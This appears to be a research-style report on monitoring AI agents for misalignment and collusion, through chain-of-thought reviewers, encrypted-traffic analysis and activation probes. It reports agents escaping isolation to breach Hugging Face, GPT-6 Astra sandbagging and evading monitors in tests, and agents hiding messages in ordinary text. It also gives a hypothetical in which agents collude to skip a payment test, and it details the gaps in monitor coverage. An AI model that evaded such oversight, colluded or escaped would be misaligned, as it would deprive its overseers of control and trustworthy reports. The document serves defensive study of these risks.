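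OpenAI has extended its monitoring considerably since July. The attack on Hugging Face began in tests where its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes a system with four layers:

- Probes on the model's activations select runs for closer reading. Because they may miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, OpenAI also passes on a random 5% of the runs they do not flag.
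- A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use.
- An investigating agent reconstructs any case that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's whole history and run code.
- For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says that it monitors every reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), every evaluation and every environment with tools. It also monitors all internal use of Codex, its programming agent. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* adds that Codex traffic and the most advanced training runs bypass the probes and go to the reviewer directly. The reviewer checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free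 up space. OpenAI intends these checks to happen at least every 30 minutes. Since September, it has also monitored customers' use of Astra with tools.

When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack through the new system, the system raised an alarm at a point about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's servers. However, OpenAI designed the system after studying the incident, and nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. A case from September is better evidence because the monitors were running at the time. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later.

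OpenAI earlier reported that less than 0.1% of its coding agents' traffic went unmonitored. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that two independent testers, METR and Redwood Research, later found that the system may have left unread about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found. Outside its most advanced training runs, alerts still reach people only during working hours, and alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off.

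Anthropic uses AI monitors to review transcripts of its internal use after the fact, and these monitors are weaker than the models they watch. According to Diario TI, the company says that most high-risk use is visible to its monitors, but gives no percentages. For some traffic, it reads only a 0.2% sample. That traffic included the runs in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. If Anthropic draws the sample at random, a single bad run has a 1 in 500 chance of being read.

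OpenAI's reviewer reads one agent's conversation and has the same context as that agent. It would see the four messages in the shop's plot if that context included them, but not the other agent's reasoning when it replied. The Cooperative AI Foundation is still looking for researchers to develop ways to detect collusion from partial records.

### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the new model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it writes there. Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Six months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* had found little such control in leading models and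 called this reassuring.

In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. These tests don't measure how often Astra would do so unprompted. However, *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the launch, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's chain of thought also contained less incriminating information in standard tests.

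OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model could receive fewer flags because it behaves better or because it is harder to monitor, and this comparison alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The decline may continue. Wang, Low and colleagues examined two indirect signs of it in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026): how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it controls the reasoning it writes. Better initial training and some changes in architecture made models better at reasoning without writing it out. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase their control over written reasoning. They conclude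 that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. Neither sign directly measures evasion, and according to Inc. Russia's report on the study, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

A developer can also damage this evidence by accident. If the program that assigns rewards during training has access to the chain of thought, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that some of OpenAI's training exposed the chain of thought in this way. The same thing happened in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for three of Anthropic's models. OpenAI presented evidence that its models' reasoning had not become harder to monitor as a result.

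Tests of monitoring may also misjudge how well it works in everyday use, because models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Exame reports that six OpenAI models did so in 57% to 84% of attempts at one test, but in 5% to 24% of the real Codex sessions examined.

### A limit on any reader of text

All these monitors look for meaning that a reader could find in the text. Agents might also hide a message in text that looks ordinary, and there is a mathematical limit on how well any monitor can detect this from the text alone. Let P(A) be the probability that an ordinary text belongs to some set A, and Q(A) the same probability for a text with a hidden message. The total variation distance d is the largest difference between the two for any set:

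d = max over A of |Q(A) − P(A)|

A monitor with a fixed threshold flags some set of texts. Its recall is Q of that set, and its false-alarm rate is P of the same set. It follows that

recall − false-alarm rate ≤ d

This holds however capable the monitor is, even if it has the exact probability of every text with and without a hidden message. Real monitors lack these probabilities and will usually do worse.

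Another common measure of how much two distributions differ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is the average, over texts with hidden messages, of the natural logarithm of Q(x)/P(x), where x is a text, and its unit is the nat. Pinsker's inequality relates the two measures:

d ≤ √(KL / 2)

With a divergence of 0.02 nats, d is at most √0.01 = 0.1. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, recall is then at most 11%. The AUROC is at most ½ + d − d²/2, or 0.595, which is close to chance. If one text in a thousand had a hidden message, at most about 1% of the alarms would be real.

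Reading more text relaxes the limit. If each message independently adds 0.02 nats of divergence, the highest possible recall at 1% false alarms rises to about 33% for ten messages (0.2 nats) and about 72% for 50. By 100 messages, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits recall, though a real monitor may still fail. This favours monitors that combine evidence over a long conversation, provided the agents keep hiding messages in it. The limit applies only to the text, so an observer who can also see what the recipient does next, or the models' activations, may do better.

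The limit affects how much a negative search result can show. OpenAI says that it has seen no evidence of Astra hiding reasoning within ordinary text. The system card, which reports OpenAI's tests of the model, also makes claims about Astra's inability to do this. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the card, argues that those claims are unjustified. If hidden reasoning changed the text only slightly, a search would probably find nothing whether or not the reasoning was there.

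## What does encrypted agent traffic reveal?

Unlike the monitors in the previous section, an eavesdropper on the online shop's network has no text to read, because the three agents' requests to their model's provider are encrypted, and so are the replies. The eavesdropper can still record how much data goes in each direction and when. In laboratory tests, classifiers have used such records to identify the topic of a conversation, the agent a person was using, and the type of task a team of agents was doing.

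### What encryption leaves visible

Data crosses the internet in packets, small units that each carry the addresses of their sender and recipient. Agents usually reach a model's provider over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption that websites use. TLS hides the contents of each packet but leaves its addresses, size and timing visible at every device along the route. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out that these devices include Wi-Fi access points, internet providers' routers and undersea cables that governments may monitor.

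Modern TLS also preserves the length of what it encrypts. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant. If the coder's request grows by 1,000 bytes because it now includes a test report, the encrypted request grows by about 1,000 bytes too. This is not a flaw in the cryptography, since hiding lengths would mean sending extra data.

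Radio intelligence services relied on the same kind of evidence in both world wars. Their operators often could not decipher an enemy message, but they could log its length, time, frequency and call sign, and use direction finders to locate the transmitter. A station that exchanged messages with many others was probably a headquarters, and a sudden rise in traffic could mean that an operation was near. Armed forces learned to hide or fake these signs. In 1941, the Japanese carriers kept radio silence on their way to Pearl Harbor, and American naval intelligence lost track of them. In 1944, Allied operators in England sent messages for a fictitious army group to help mislead Germany about where the Allies would invade France. Even without such countermeasures, an analyst could usually tell that a headquarters had become busy but not what it had ordered.

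### Why streamed text forms a pattern

A language model produces its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as it is ready, so the user can start reading. If every token travels in its own packet, the packet sizes reveal the length of each token. Zhang, Deng and colleagues give the example of an answer that begins "Sure, there is a", whose tokens have lengths of 6, 6, 3 and 2, counting spaces. Other phrases have the same lengths, but few of them would sensibly start an answer.

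The timing can depend on the text as well. Some services speed up their models by having a quick method propose several tokens, which the main model then checks in a single pass. Predictable wording arrives in larger groups of tokens than surprising wording, with short pauses between groups. *NETECHO* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this reveals, using only the number of tokens in each group. It used medical questions whose answers fell into ten classes. For DeepSeek's chatbot, a classifier picked the right class 73% of the time. For GPT-4o, which nearly always sent two tokens together, it was right 11% of the time, or about chance.

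Agent traffic has longer pauses than plain conversation, because the model has to wait while a tool runs. In recordings by Zhang, Deng and colleagues, an agent that searched the web produced one burst of traffic while it retrieved papers and another while it summarised them. An agent that drew pictures wrote a short description, paused, and then produced a large transfer. Traffic from plain conversation was more even. *ANT* (2026), which introduces a dataset of agent traffic, also finds bursts near the start of each basic step in an agent's work.

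The shop's coding agent would produce a similar traffic pattern. It sends a long request with part of the program, and the model streams back a short command to run the tests. The connection goes quiet while they run, and the next request is longer because it includes their output. An eavesdropper who saw this cycle repeat all afternoon could reasonably guess that someone was developing software.

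### Recognising the topic of a conversation

In 2024, Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn and Yisroel Mirsky trained a language model to guess an AI assistant's answers from the lengths of their tokens. The attack required exact token lengths. Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts AI models, responded that March by adding text of random length to each token. Other providers padded the output of their chat pages or put several tokens into each packet. These changes largely stopped attacks of this kind.

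McDonald and Bar Or tried a less ambitious attack that still worked when providers grouped tokens. Their classifiers only had to decide whether a conversation was about one chosen topic, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about this topic, then sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, hosted by 11 companies. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and trained classifiers on the sizes and times of the encrypted replies. They tested the classifiers on 20 of the 100 versions, which they had left out of training.

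The paper scores the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall, and treats 50% as chance. The classifiers scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. Amazon's two models and a small Microsoft model were the hardest to attack, with scores between 71% and 78%. Packet sizes carried most of the information. With timing alone, the best classifier averaged only about 72%.

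However, the topic was very narrow. All 100 versions asked more or less whether money laundering is legal, so a model's answers are probably very similar. A classifier that recognises these answers might do much worse on a broad topic such as banking, where answers vary more.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic. They estimate that for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. The test was too small to establish that precision. Even a classifier that raised no false alarms on the 11,716 harmless questions could have an actual false-alarm rate of 0.025%, and its precision at 20% recall would then be about 7%. A single false alarm can also change the projection sharply. For four of the models, precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when recall rises from 20% to 50%, which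 is what one false alarm among about 2,300 harmless conversations would produce. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues found that an attacker could also use traffic to tell several topics apart. Using token lengths as well as group sizes, their classifier chose the right one of ten medical classes 73% of the time for GPT-4o's programming interface and 94% of the time for DeepSeek's. For legal texts, the figures were 81% and 89%. They also report recovering about 70% of the information in whole conversations. But their attacker had collected thousands of examples from the same application, and the questions followed a fixed format. Each medical question, for instance, was a request to choose from a list the disease that best fitted the symptoms. The shop's agents write much less uniform requests.

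### Recognising which agent is running

Zhang, Deng and colleagues built AgentPrint to identify which agent a person is using from encrypted traffic. They chose 50 popular GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users have adapted for purposes such as writing or programming. They prepared 150 requests for each GPT and recorded the encrypted traffic between a browser and the service, keeping 7,311 recordings after discarding poor ones. AgentPrint divides each recording into 1,800 equal time intervals and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction in each interval. A neural network then learns each agent's traffic pattern from these counts.

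When every recording came from one of the 50 agents, the average F1 score for identifying the agent was 0.866. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. A classifier that also recognised what the agent was doing, such as analysing a document or creating an image, scored 0.92 according to the paper's main text and 0.89 according to its appendix.

Part of this success comes from the choice of agents and requests. Zhang, Deng and colleagues left out GPTs that behaved like ordinary ChatGPT, and they wrote requests that would activate each agent's special functions. They also discarded short conversations without tool use. AgentPrint most often confused agents that produced mainly plain text. Traffic from visits to outside websites also helped, because some agents send users to distinctive pages. Without it, the F1 score fell to 0.824.

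A closed-world test, in which every recording belongs to a known agent, is easier than real eavesdropping. Zhang, Deng and colleagues therefore added 428 recordings of 166 other GPTs, which AgentPrint had to reject as unknown. Its F1 score was 0.848, almost the same as in the closed-world test. The result may not hold on a real network, because more than 750,000 GPTs existed in October 2024 and the unknown agents might easily outnumber the known ones.

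The researchers then tested whether a list of the agents a person uses could reveal that person's occupation. They surveyed 49 people about the agents they would use at work and simulated AgentPrint's errors, without recording anyone's traffic. The correct group of occupations was among the method's first three guesses 69% of the time. Always guessing the same three groups (managers, technologists, and clerical and service workers) would have been right 67% of the time, because 33 of the 49 people belonged to them. The method's first guess is better evidence, since it was correct for 46% of the participants, while always guessing "manager" would have been correct for 27%.

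### Recognising the task of a team

AgentPrint monitors one person using one agent. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks on Cloud LLM Services* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) also includes traffic from teams of agents. Its observer sees only each packet's size, time and direction, not its addresses, and knows when each conversation or team run begins and ends.

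The first part of the benchmark covers 60,000 exchanges between a user and a model. The researchers sent 60 prompts to 10 models, 100 times each, and summarised each recording in 168 numerical features. They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to identify the model from these features. Its headline accuracy is 97.7%, compared with 10% by chance. It was still about 96% accurate when it had only one recording of each prompt per model.

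Most of this information lies in the bursts, unbroken runs of packets in the same direction. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information, and Pouryousef and colleagues estimate that the number of bytes in the bursts reveals 3.02 of those bits. But the size of the smallest burst in a reply hardly varied for a given model and took eight different values across the ten models. Much of the accuracy may therefore come from fixed formatting in the software that serves the model rather than from what the model wrote.

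The type of prompt was harder to recognise. The six types included writing code, solving mathematical problems and summarising. When tested on new prompts, classifiers that used only the replies were right 67% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. The abstract gives 76.7% without explaining the difference. These classifiers most often confused code with mathematics, and answers to both tend to proceed in steps. Classifiers that used only the requests were right 52% of the time, largely because one type had much longer prompts than the others.

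For the second part, teams of two to five agents worked on ten types of task:

- bargaining
- research
- coding
- database work
- fixing bugs
- resolving reported software issues
- writing long reports
- clinical reasoning
- analysing contracts
- debating

Each type had 15 tasks, which the teams repeated up to 15 times under two structures. In the star, a central planner relayed all messages, much as the shop's lead does. In the graph, every agent could message every other agent. The observer saw the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, but not the traffic among the agents.

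The abstract reports 2,838 successful team runs, but the methods section reports 4,070, of which 3,970 had usable recordings. Accuracy is up to 90.7% in the abstract and about 85% in the detailed results. The abstract may describe a different version of the data. The figures below come from the detailed results and are balanced accuracies, which average recall over the ten task types so that frequent types count no more than rare ones.

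| What the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |
| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Workflow features, without sizes | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% |

All repetitions of a given task were in either the training data or the test data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a task it had already seen. One agent's traffic was often enough because its work reflects what the whole team is doing. A teammate's message may also become visible indirectly. When the reviewer in the shop receives a long message from the coder, the reviewer's next request to its model includes that message and is therefore longer.

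The workflow features describe the timing and order of the traffic, such as how long the agents are silent and how many bursts they produce, but not packet sizes or byte counts. These features alone gave accuracies of 54% and 59%, which suggests that hiding sizes would leave the type of task partly visible, because some tasks need more rounds of discussion or longer waits for tools.

Sizes account for the other 27 to 31 points, but they may reveal less about the work than that figure suggests. Four of the ten task types came from one collection of multi-agent tasks, and the other six each came from a separate collection. Each collection has its own format and typical length. A classifier could partly succeed by using the difference in length between contracts and debate topics, or by detecting a collection's standard instructions. The most useful feature under both structures was the size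 of the larger bursts that agents sent to the model, which fits this explanation. Traffic from agents analysing a short contract in another format might look quite different.

### Would it work on a real network?

The experiment with teams favoured the observer in several ways. All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on the researchers' own server, and the researchers recorded the traffic inside that machine, so the recordings lack most of the internet's delays and congestion. A commercial service also shares its computers among many customers, whose requests affect one another's timing.

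The observer also had to know when each run began and ended. The shop's engineer might run several agent teams at once while colleagues use the same connection for video calls. Someone who intercepted this traffic would first have to work out which packets belonged to each run.

Teams differ in structure too. In this experiment, Pouryousef and colleagues' classifier was right 83% of the time when they trained and tested it on the same structure, but only 52% of the time when they trained it on one structure and tested it on the other. That is still five times chance, but the drop means the classifier had learned how a particular kind of team communicates as well as what the team was working on. An eavesdropper would need recordings of teams similar to the target, and might not know which teams are similar. The test changed only the structure, and accuracy could fall further if the agents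 also ran on a different model, since the researchers found that each model leaves its own pattern.

Like the first test of AgentPrint, the test of team tasks was closed-world, so the classifier would assign a run to one of the ten types even if the team were doing something else, such as planning a conference. Some of the types also overlap, so the shop's repair could count as coding, bug fixing or resolving a software issue. Confusing these types might hardly matter to an eavesdropper who only wants to know whether the team develops software, but it lowers the published accuracy as much as any other error.

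On an ordinary network, the observer may not know that a program is an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes a "behavioural twin", which is the same program as an agent, but connected to a service unrelated to AI. Canale and Soulis tested detectors on one Windows computer with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI programs and 9 harmless programs. Two rules based only on the pattern of processes and connections flagged every twin as an agent. A detector that also looked up the identity of the remote service flagged none of the twins and detected every agent in most runs.

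Even identifying the service can be hard. An agent may reach its model through an intermediary that resells many models, and a model running on the shop's own computer would send nothing over the internet. Canale and Soulis had access to the computer itself, and its record of recently visited services helped them, but that record lasted only one to five minutes. When an agent worked in short intervals, their detector found it in about one scan out of three.

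### Padding, batching and added noise

A provider can make traffic less informative by padding messages with extra data, batching several tokens into each packet, or adding dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured each method against their test for the money-laundering question. They tested padding on real traffic and simulated the other two methods on their recordings.

| Defence | Model | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
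|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | GPT-4o-mini, hosted by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Batches of five tokens | GPT-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | GPT-4o-mini, hosted by OpenAI | 98.1% | 93.3% | Usually two to three times the traffic |

The scores are again areas under the precision-recall curve. These defences worked unusually poorly for GPT-4o-mini. Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most other models tested, but made no difference for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which already sent about 55 tokens at a time. Injecting packets reduced the score based on sizes from 90% to 72% for one of xAI's models.

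When target conversations are rare, an eavesdropper needs an extremely low false-alarm rate, and even a five-point drop in accuracy can make that rate unattainable. McDonald and Bar Or judge that random padding probably makes the attack too weak to be a practical risk with current techniques. Better techniques could change this, and their own classifiers improved steadily as they collected more data.

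After McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem in June 2025, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October. Some other companies declined to do so, and several never replied. All the *Whisper Leak* results predate these changes, so they don't show how exposed the same services are now.

Protection also depends on how a user reaches the model. Zhang, Wu and colleagues surveyed seven common arrangements and found full defences in only one, the chat pages run by the largest providers. Agents usually connect through a programming interface, where most providers' only defence was to batch a few tokens together. Adding padding there requires changing a standard format that many programs expect. A company can also undo its provider's protection by accident. If its application receives tokens in batches but sends them to users one at a time, anyone watching the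 second connection can see the individual lengths again. When the researchers tested such an application, the classifier's accuracy on medical questions was 92%, compared with 73% for the direct connection to the same model.

The shop's engineer could turn off streaming so that each reply arrives whole, since nobody watches the agents' text appear as users of a chat service do. This would hide the timing of individual tokens, but the sizes of the requests and replies and the time each reply took would remain visible. In Pouryousef and colleagues' test, classifying prompts by type was 37% accurate using the total volume of the reply, compared with 67% using all the features of a streamed reply. This comparison is only indirect evidence of the effect, because they never switched streaming off.

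None of these steps hides the pauses while tools run. Sending packets of equal size at a constant rate would hide nearly everything, including whether the agents are working at all, but the connection would have to carry data all day and the agents would have to wait their turn to send. Pouryousef and colleagues discussed padding, batching and dummy packets for teams of agents but did not measure their effect. They tested two simpler defenses against identifying single models. Rewording the prompts reduced the classifier's accuracy from 93% to 70%, and changing how randomly the model chooses its words reduced it to between 75% and 89%. Both results are for an eavesdropper who does not retrain the classifier on the altered traffic.

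### What could an eavesdropper conclude about the shop's team?

With enough recordings of similar teams, an eavesdropper might be able to tell that the shop's agents are repairing software. The traffic might also show when the work began, when the tests ran and when the team stopped. It would not show that the fault was in the checkout page, unless the eavesdropper had trained a classifier specifically on that kind of repair.

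Suppose the coder and the reviewer skip the payment test because they want the faulty change to go live. The only trace might be a missing pause where the test usually runs. An honest team's traffic would also lack the pause if the test was broken, or if it had already run that day and the result was still valid. If the pause is equally likely to be missing whether or not the agents are colluding, its absence does not change the probability of collusion. An eavesdropper also cannot rerun the reviewer under other conditions, as Ward and colleagues' test of intent requires.

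Researchers studying encrypted agent traffic have mostly tried to recognise topics, agents and tasks. *ANT* comes closer to addressing harm, because its benchmark includes identifying risk in an agent's run as well as the scenario and the individual steps. Even a reliable warning that a run is risky would not show whether the agent had misunderstood its instructions, followed a malicious request or pursued a goal of its own.

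Metadata is more useful to an operator who knows what the agents are allowed to do. If the shop's agents may contact only their model's provider, a connection to any other address breaks that rule, whatever the packets contain. Such a connection would have been strong evidence of a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from an environment meant to isolate them. It would not have shown that the agents were looking for a scorer. Investigators learned that from the messages and the chains of thought.

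Network logs can also expose altered transcripts like those from the July attack, provided the agents have no access to the logs. If a transcript shows that an agent was idle but the log shows that it sent several megabytes to an unfamiliar server, the operator knows which minutes to examine.

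## Can coordination be read from the models' internal activations?

If the shop's engineer runs the agents' model on the shop's own computers, the engineer can record the activations behind every message, which are the numbers the model computes while writing it. The coder's remark that the payment test is running slowly would come with thousands of these numbers. An honest coder and a colluding one might write the same remark, but their activations could differ because they depend on everything in the agent's context, including private messages that the engineer has not found. Activations stay inside each model, unlike latent messages, which agents send to one another.

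### How a linear probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. A linear probe turns one of these vectors into a score by taking a weighted sum of its numbers. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained such probes to distinguish colluding agents from honest ones. They simulated four-agent committees in which two agents had secret instructions to collude. They recorded vectors from the middle layers of each agent's model at the end of that agent's public messages.

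They rescaled each number to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Logistic regression, a standard method for separating two classes, then found the weights that best distinguished the colluders. Scaled to a total length of 1, these weights form a direction d. The score of agent j, whose rescaled vector is z_j, is

s_j = z_j · d

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A high score means that the agent's vector resembles those of the colluders in the training data.

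Suppose the vectors in the shop's team have only two numbers, and d = (0.6, 0.8). The coder's vector is (1.4, 1.2), so its score is 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.8. The reviewer's vector is (2.2, 0.6), which also gives 1.8. If honest agents' scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 4% of them score 1.8 or higher. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires a threshold of 2.33, which neither agent reaches.

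The two agents' scores add up to 3.6. The sum of two independent honest scores has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the pair is 3.6 / 1.41 ≈ 2.55 standard deviations above the honest average. Only about 0.5% of honest pairs score that high, so the pair crosses the 1% threshold although neither agent does on its own.

This calculation assumes that the engineer suspected these two agents in advance. A group of ten agents contains 45 pairs, so about one such pair would turn up by chance in every four honest groups. Honest agents' scores may also rise together, perhaps because the agents are all reading the same heated argument, which would make high sums more common.

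### NARCBench

Rose and colleagues built a benchmark, NARCBench, to test whether probes trained on one kind of collusion detect other kinds. It has three tiers:

- Core consists of 50 committee decisions in 17 fields, such as medicine and finance. Two agents try to steer the vote toward an option chosen in advance. The researchers train the probe on 16 fields and test it on the remaining one, repeating this for each field.
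- Transfer covers six other kinds of teamwork, including reviewing code, recommending shares and writing a news story. The probe has seen only committees.
- Stego is a blackjack game in which one player counts cards and passes the count to a partner through casual table talk. Each pair invents its own signals. The probe has again seen only committees.

Each scenario has an honest version for comparison. For the Core tier, Rose and colleagues kept only the 36 collusion runs in which both colluders voted for their target and their messages showed coordination, so the results exclude failed attempts to collude.

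The researchers compared five ways of combining evidence from the four agents. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models they tested.

| Method | What it calculates | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak suspicion | The highest of the four scores | 1.00 | 0.56–0.90 | 0.74–1.00 |
| Deception split | Average of the top two scores minus average of the other two | 1.00 | 0.65–0.92 | 0.40–0.99 |
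| Asymmetry probe | A classifier that uses the scores' average, variance, range and split | 1.00 | 0.64–0.93 | 0.65–1.00 |
| Sorted concatenation | A classifier that uses all four vectors, ordered by score | 1.00 | 0.62–0.89 | 0.77–1.00 |
| Activation alignment | Average similarity between the agents' vectors | 0.91–1.00 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.76–1.00 |

On Stego, the best method for each model scored at least 0.99, but the best method varied by model. Activation alignment scored 0.99 for GPT-OSS-20B but only 0.76 for a version of DeepSeek-R1, for which sorted concatenation scored perfectly. An operator facing a new kind of collusion would have to choose a method before seeing such results. Statistical theory is little help, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how far collusion shifts each agent's score. The highest score is the natural test if one agent stands out, while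 the split is better if two agents shift moderately.

### The drop on unfamiliar teams

The Transfer results vary greatly between kinds of teamwork. In one kind, which resembles the plot in the shop, a developer submits code with a hidden security flaw and a complicit reviewer comments only on its style. Peak suspicion perfectly separated these runs from the honest ones for two of the four models. In another kind, the colluders write a program and its tests so that a flaw gets through to release. Here, peak suspicion had an AUROC of 0.32 for Qwen3-32B, meaning it was usually higher in honest runs than in collusive ones. These figures are rough because there were at most six collusive and six honest runs of each kind.

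For Llama-3.1-70B, the model with the best overall results, the strongest method detected only 38% of the Transfer cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. This result is uncertain because Transfer has only 36 honest runs.

When Rose and colleagues used a larger group of eight agents running Qwen3-32B, two of them colluding, the AUROCs fell to between 0.45 and 0.64 on Transfer but stayed close to 1 on Stego.

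The Stego results show that probes have a limited advantage over reading text. As a text monitor, Qwen3-32B caught 1 of the 20 card-counting teams. Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, caught 11 with no false alarms after seeing examples from Core, the same material the probes learned from. With examples of card counting, it caught all 20, again with no false alarms. The table talk therefore contained a readable signal, but the probes found the collusion without examples of card counting.

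All of these colluders had secret instructions in their input, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than a decision to follow it. Rose and colleagues also tested their probes on agents without such instructions, using a set-up from other researchers in which two agents had to check each other's work. A software fault cut the agents' messages too short for proper checking, but they sometimes approved the work anyway. The researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive, and an agent wrote about colluding in only 2 of these. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have judged badly, in which case there was no collusion to detect.

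Repeated observation could help. Rose and colleagues describe an alarm that keeps a running total, starting at 1, and multiplies it each round by a factor based on the new evidence. If this factor averages at most 1 for honest agents, whatever happened in earlier rounds, an alarm that goes off at 100 would have at most a 1% chance of ever flagging an honest conversation, however long it lasted. Rose and colleagues leave testing to future work, and the guarantee would fail if honest agents in a new setting scored higher than those used to choose the factors.

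### Measuring distance from normal agents

A probe of this kind needs examples of collusion. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, describe AcMAS, which starts from examples of normal work. It takes the vector from the model's last layer at the end of each response, scales it to length 1, and averages these vectors over normal runs to form a prototype μ. For a new response with vector h, the distance from normal is

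δ = 1 − (h / ‖h‖) · μ

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. AcMAS flags the agent if δ exceeds a threshold, which was 0.12 in the experiments. About 50 normal runs were enough for a good prototype. Xu and colleagues still needed examples of attacks to set the threshold.

They tested AcMAS on agents that an attacker had compromised with disguised instructions, false tool results or false memories. When all agents worked in rounds, AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.94, against 0.72 for graph detectors. When agents worked at irregular times, as the shop's team does, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the graph detectors 0.38. Graph detectors depend on the order of exchanges between agents, whereas AcMAS judges each agent separately.

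AcMAS had a false-alarm rate between 4% and 7%, which is high for a monitor that checks every response. If 1% of responses came from compromised agents, then with a recall of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, only about one alarm in six would be real. Xu and colleagues varied the share of compromised agents from none to 40%. AcMAS can also mistake unfamiliar work for an attack. Its accuracy fell when the researchers moved it to a new kind of task and recovered after they added normal examples of that task.

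The agents did not plan any of the attacks themselves. AcMAS would flag the shop's coder and reviewer only if colluding moved at least one of them far enough from normal. Unlike the engineer, who added the two scores of 1.8, it would not add up two moderate distances.

AcMAS can also shift a flagged agent's activations toward the prototype and have it answer again, instead of shutting the agent out. With this intervention, about 4% of attacks succeeded, compared with 85% to 91% without a defence. This helps keep a team working, but the operator doesn't learn from it what the compromised agent was trying to do.

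### A list of words the model is disposed to say

A score or a distance says little about the content of an agent's plan. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a readout that consists of words. A model's last layer produces a vector, and the model converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Vectors in the middle layers are in a different form, so the same conversion can give misleading results there. The researchers therefore estimate how a small change in a middle layer would change the last layer, both at the current token and at later ones, and average this over many prompts:

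J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ(t) is the vector at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final is the vector at the last layer. Multiplying J_ℓ by the model's conversion table gives a direction in the middle layer for each token. The tokens whose directions best match the current vector are the ones the model is disposed to output, now or later, though it may never do so. The J-space is the set of vectors that can be formed by adding up at most 25 of these directions.

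If "France" is active in the J-space, for example, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. But Anthropic says most of what a model does, including writing fluently and recalling simple facts, does not involve the J-space. When its researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally but lost its more complex abilities. A model may therefore be using information in another form even if the word for it is missing from the readout.

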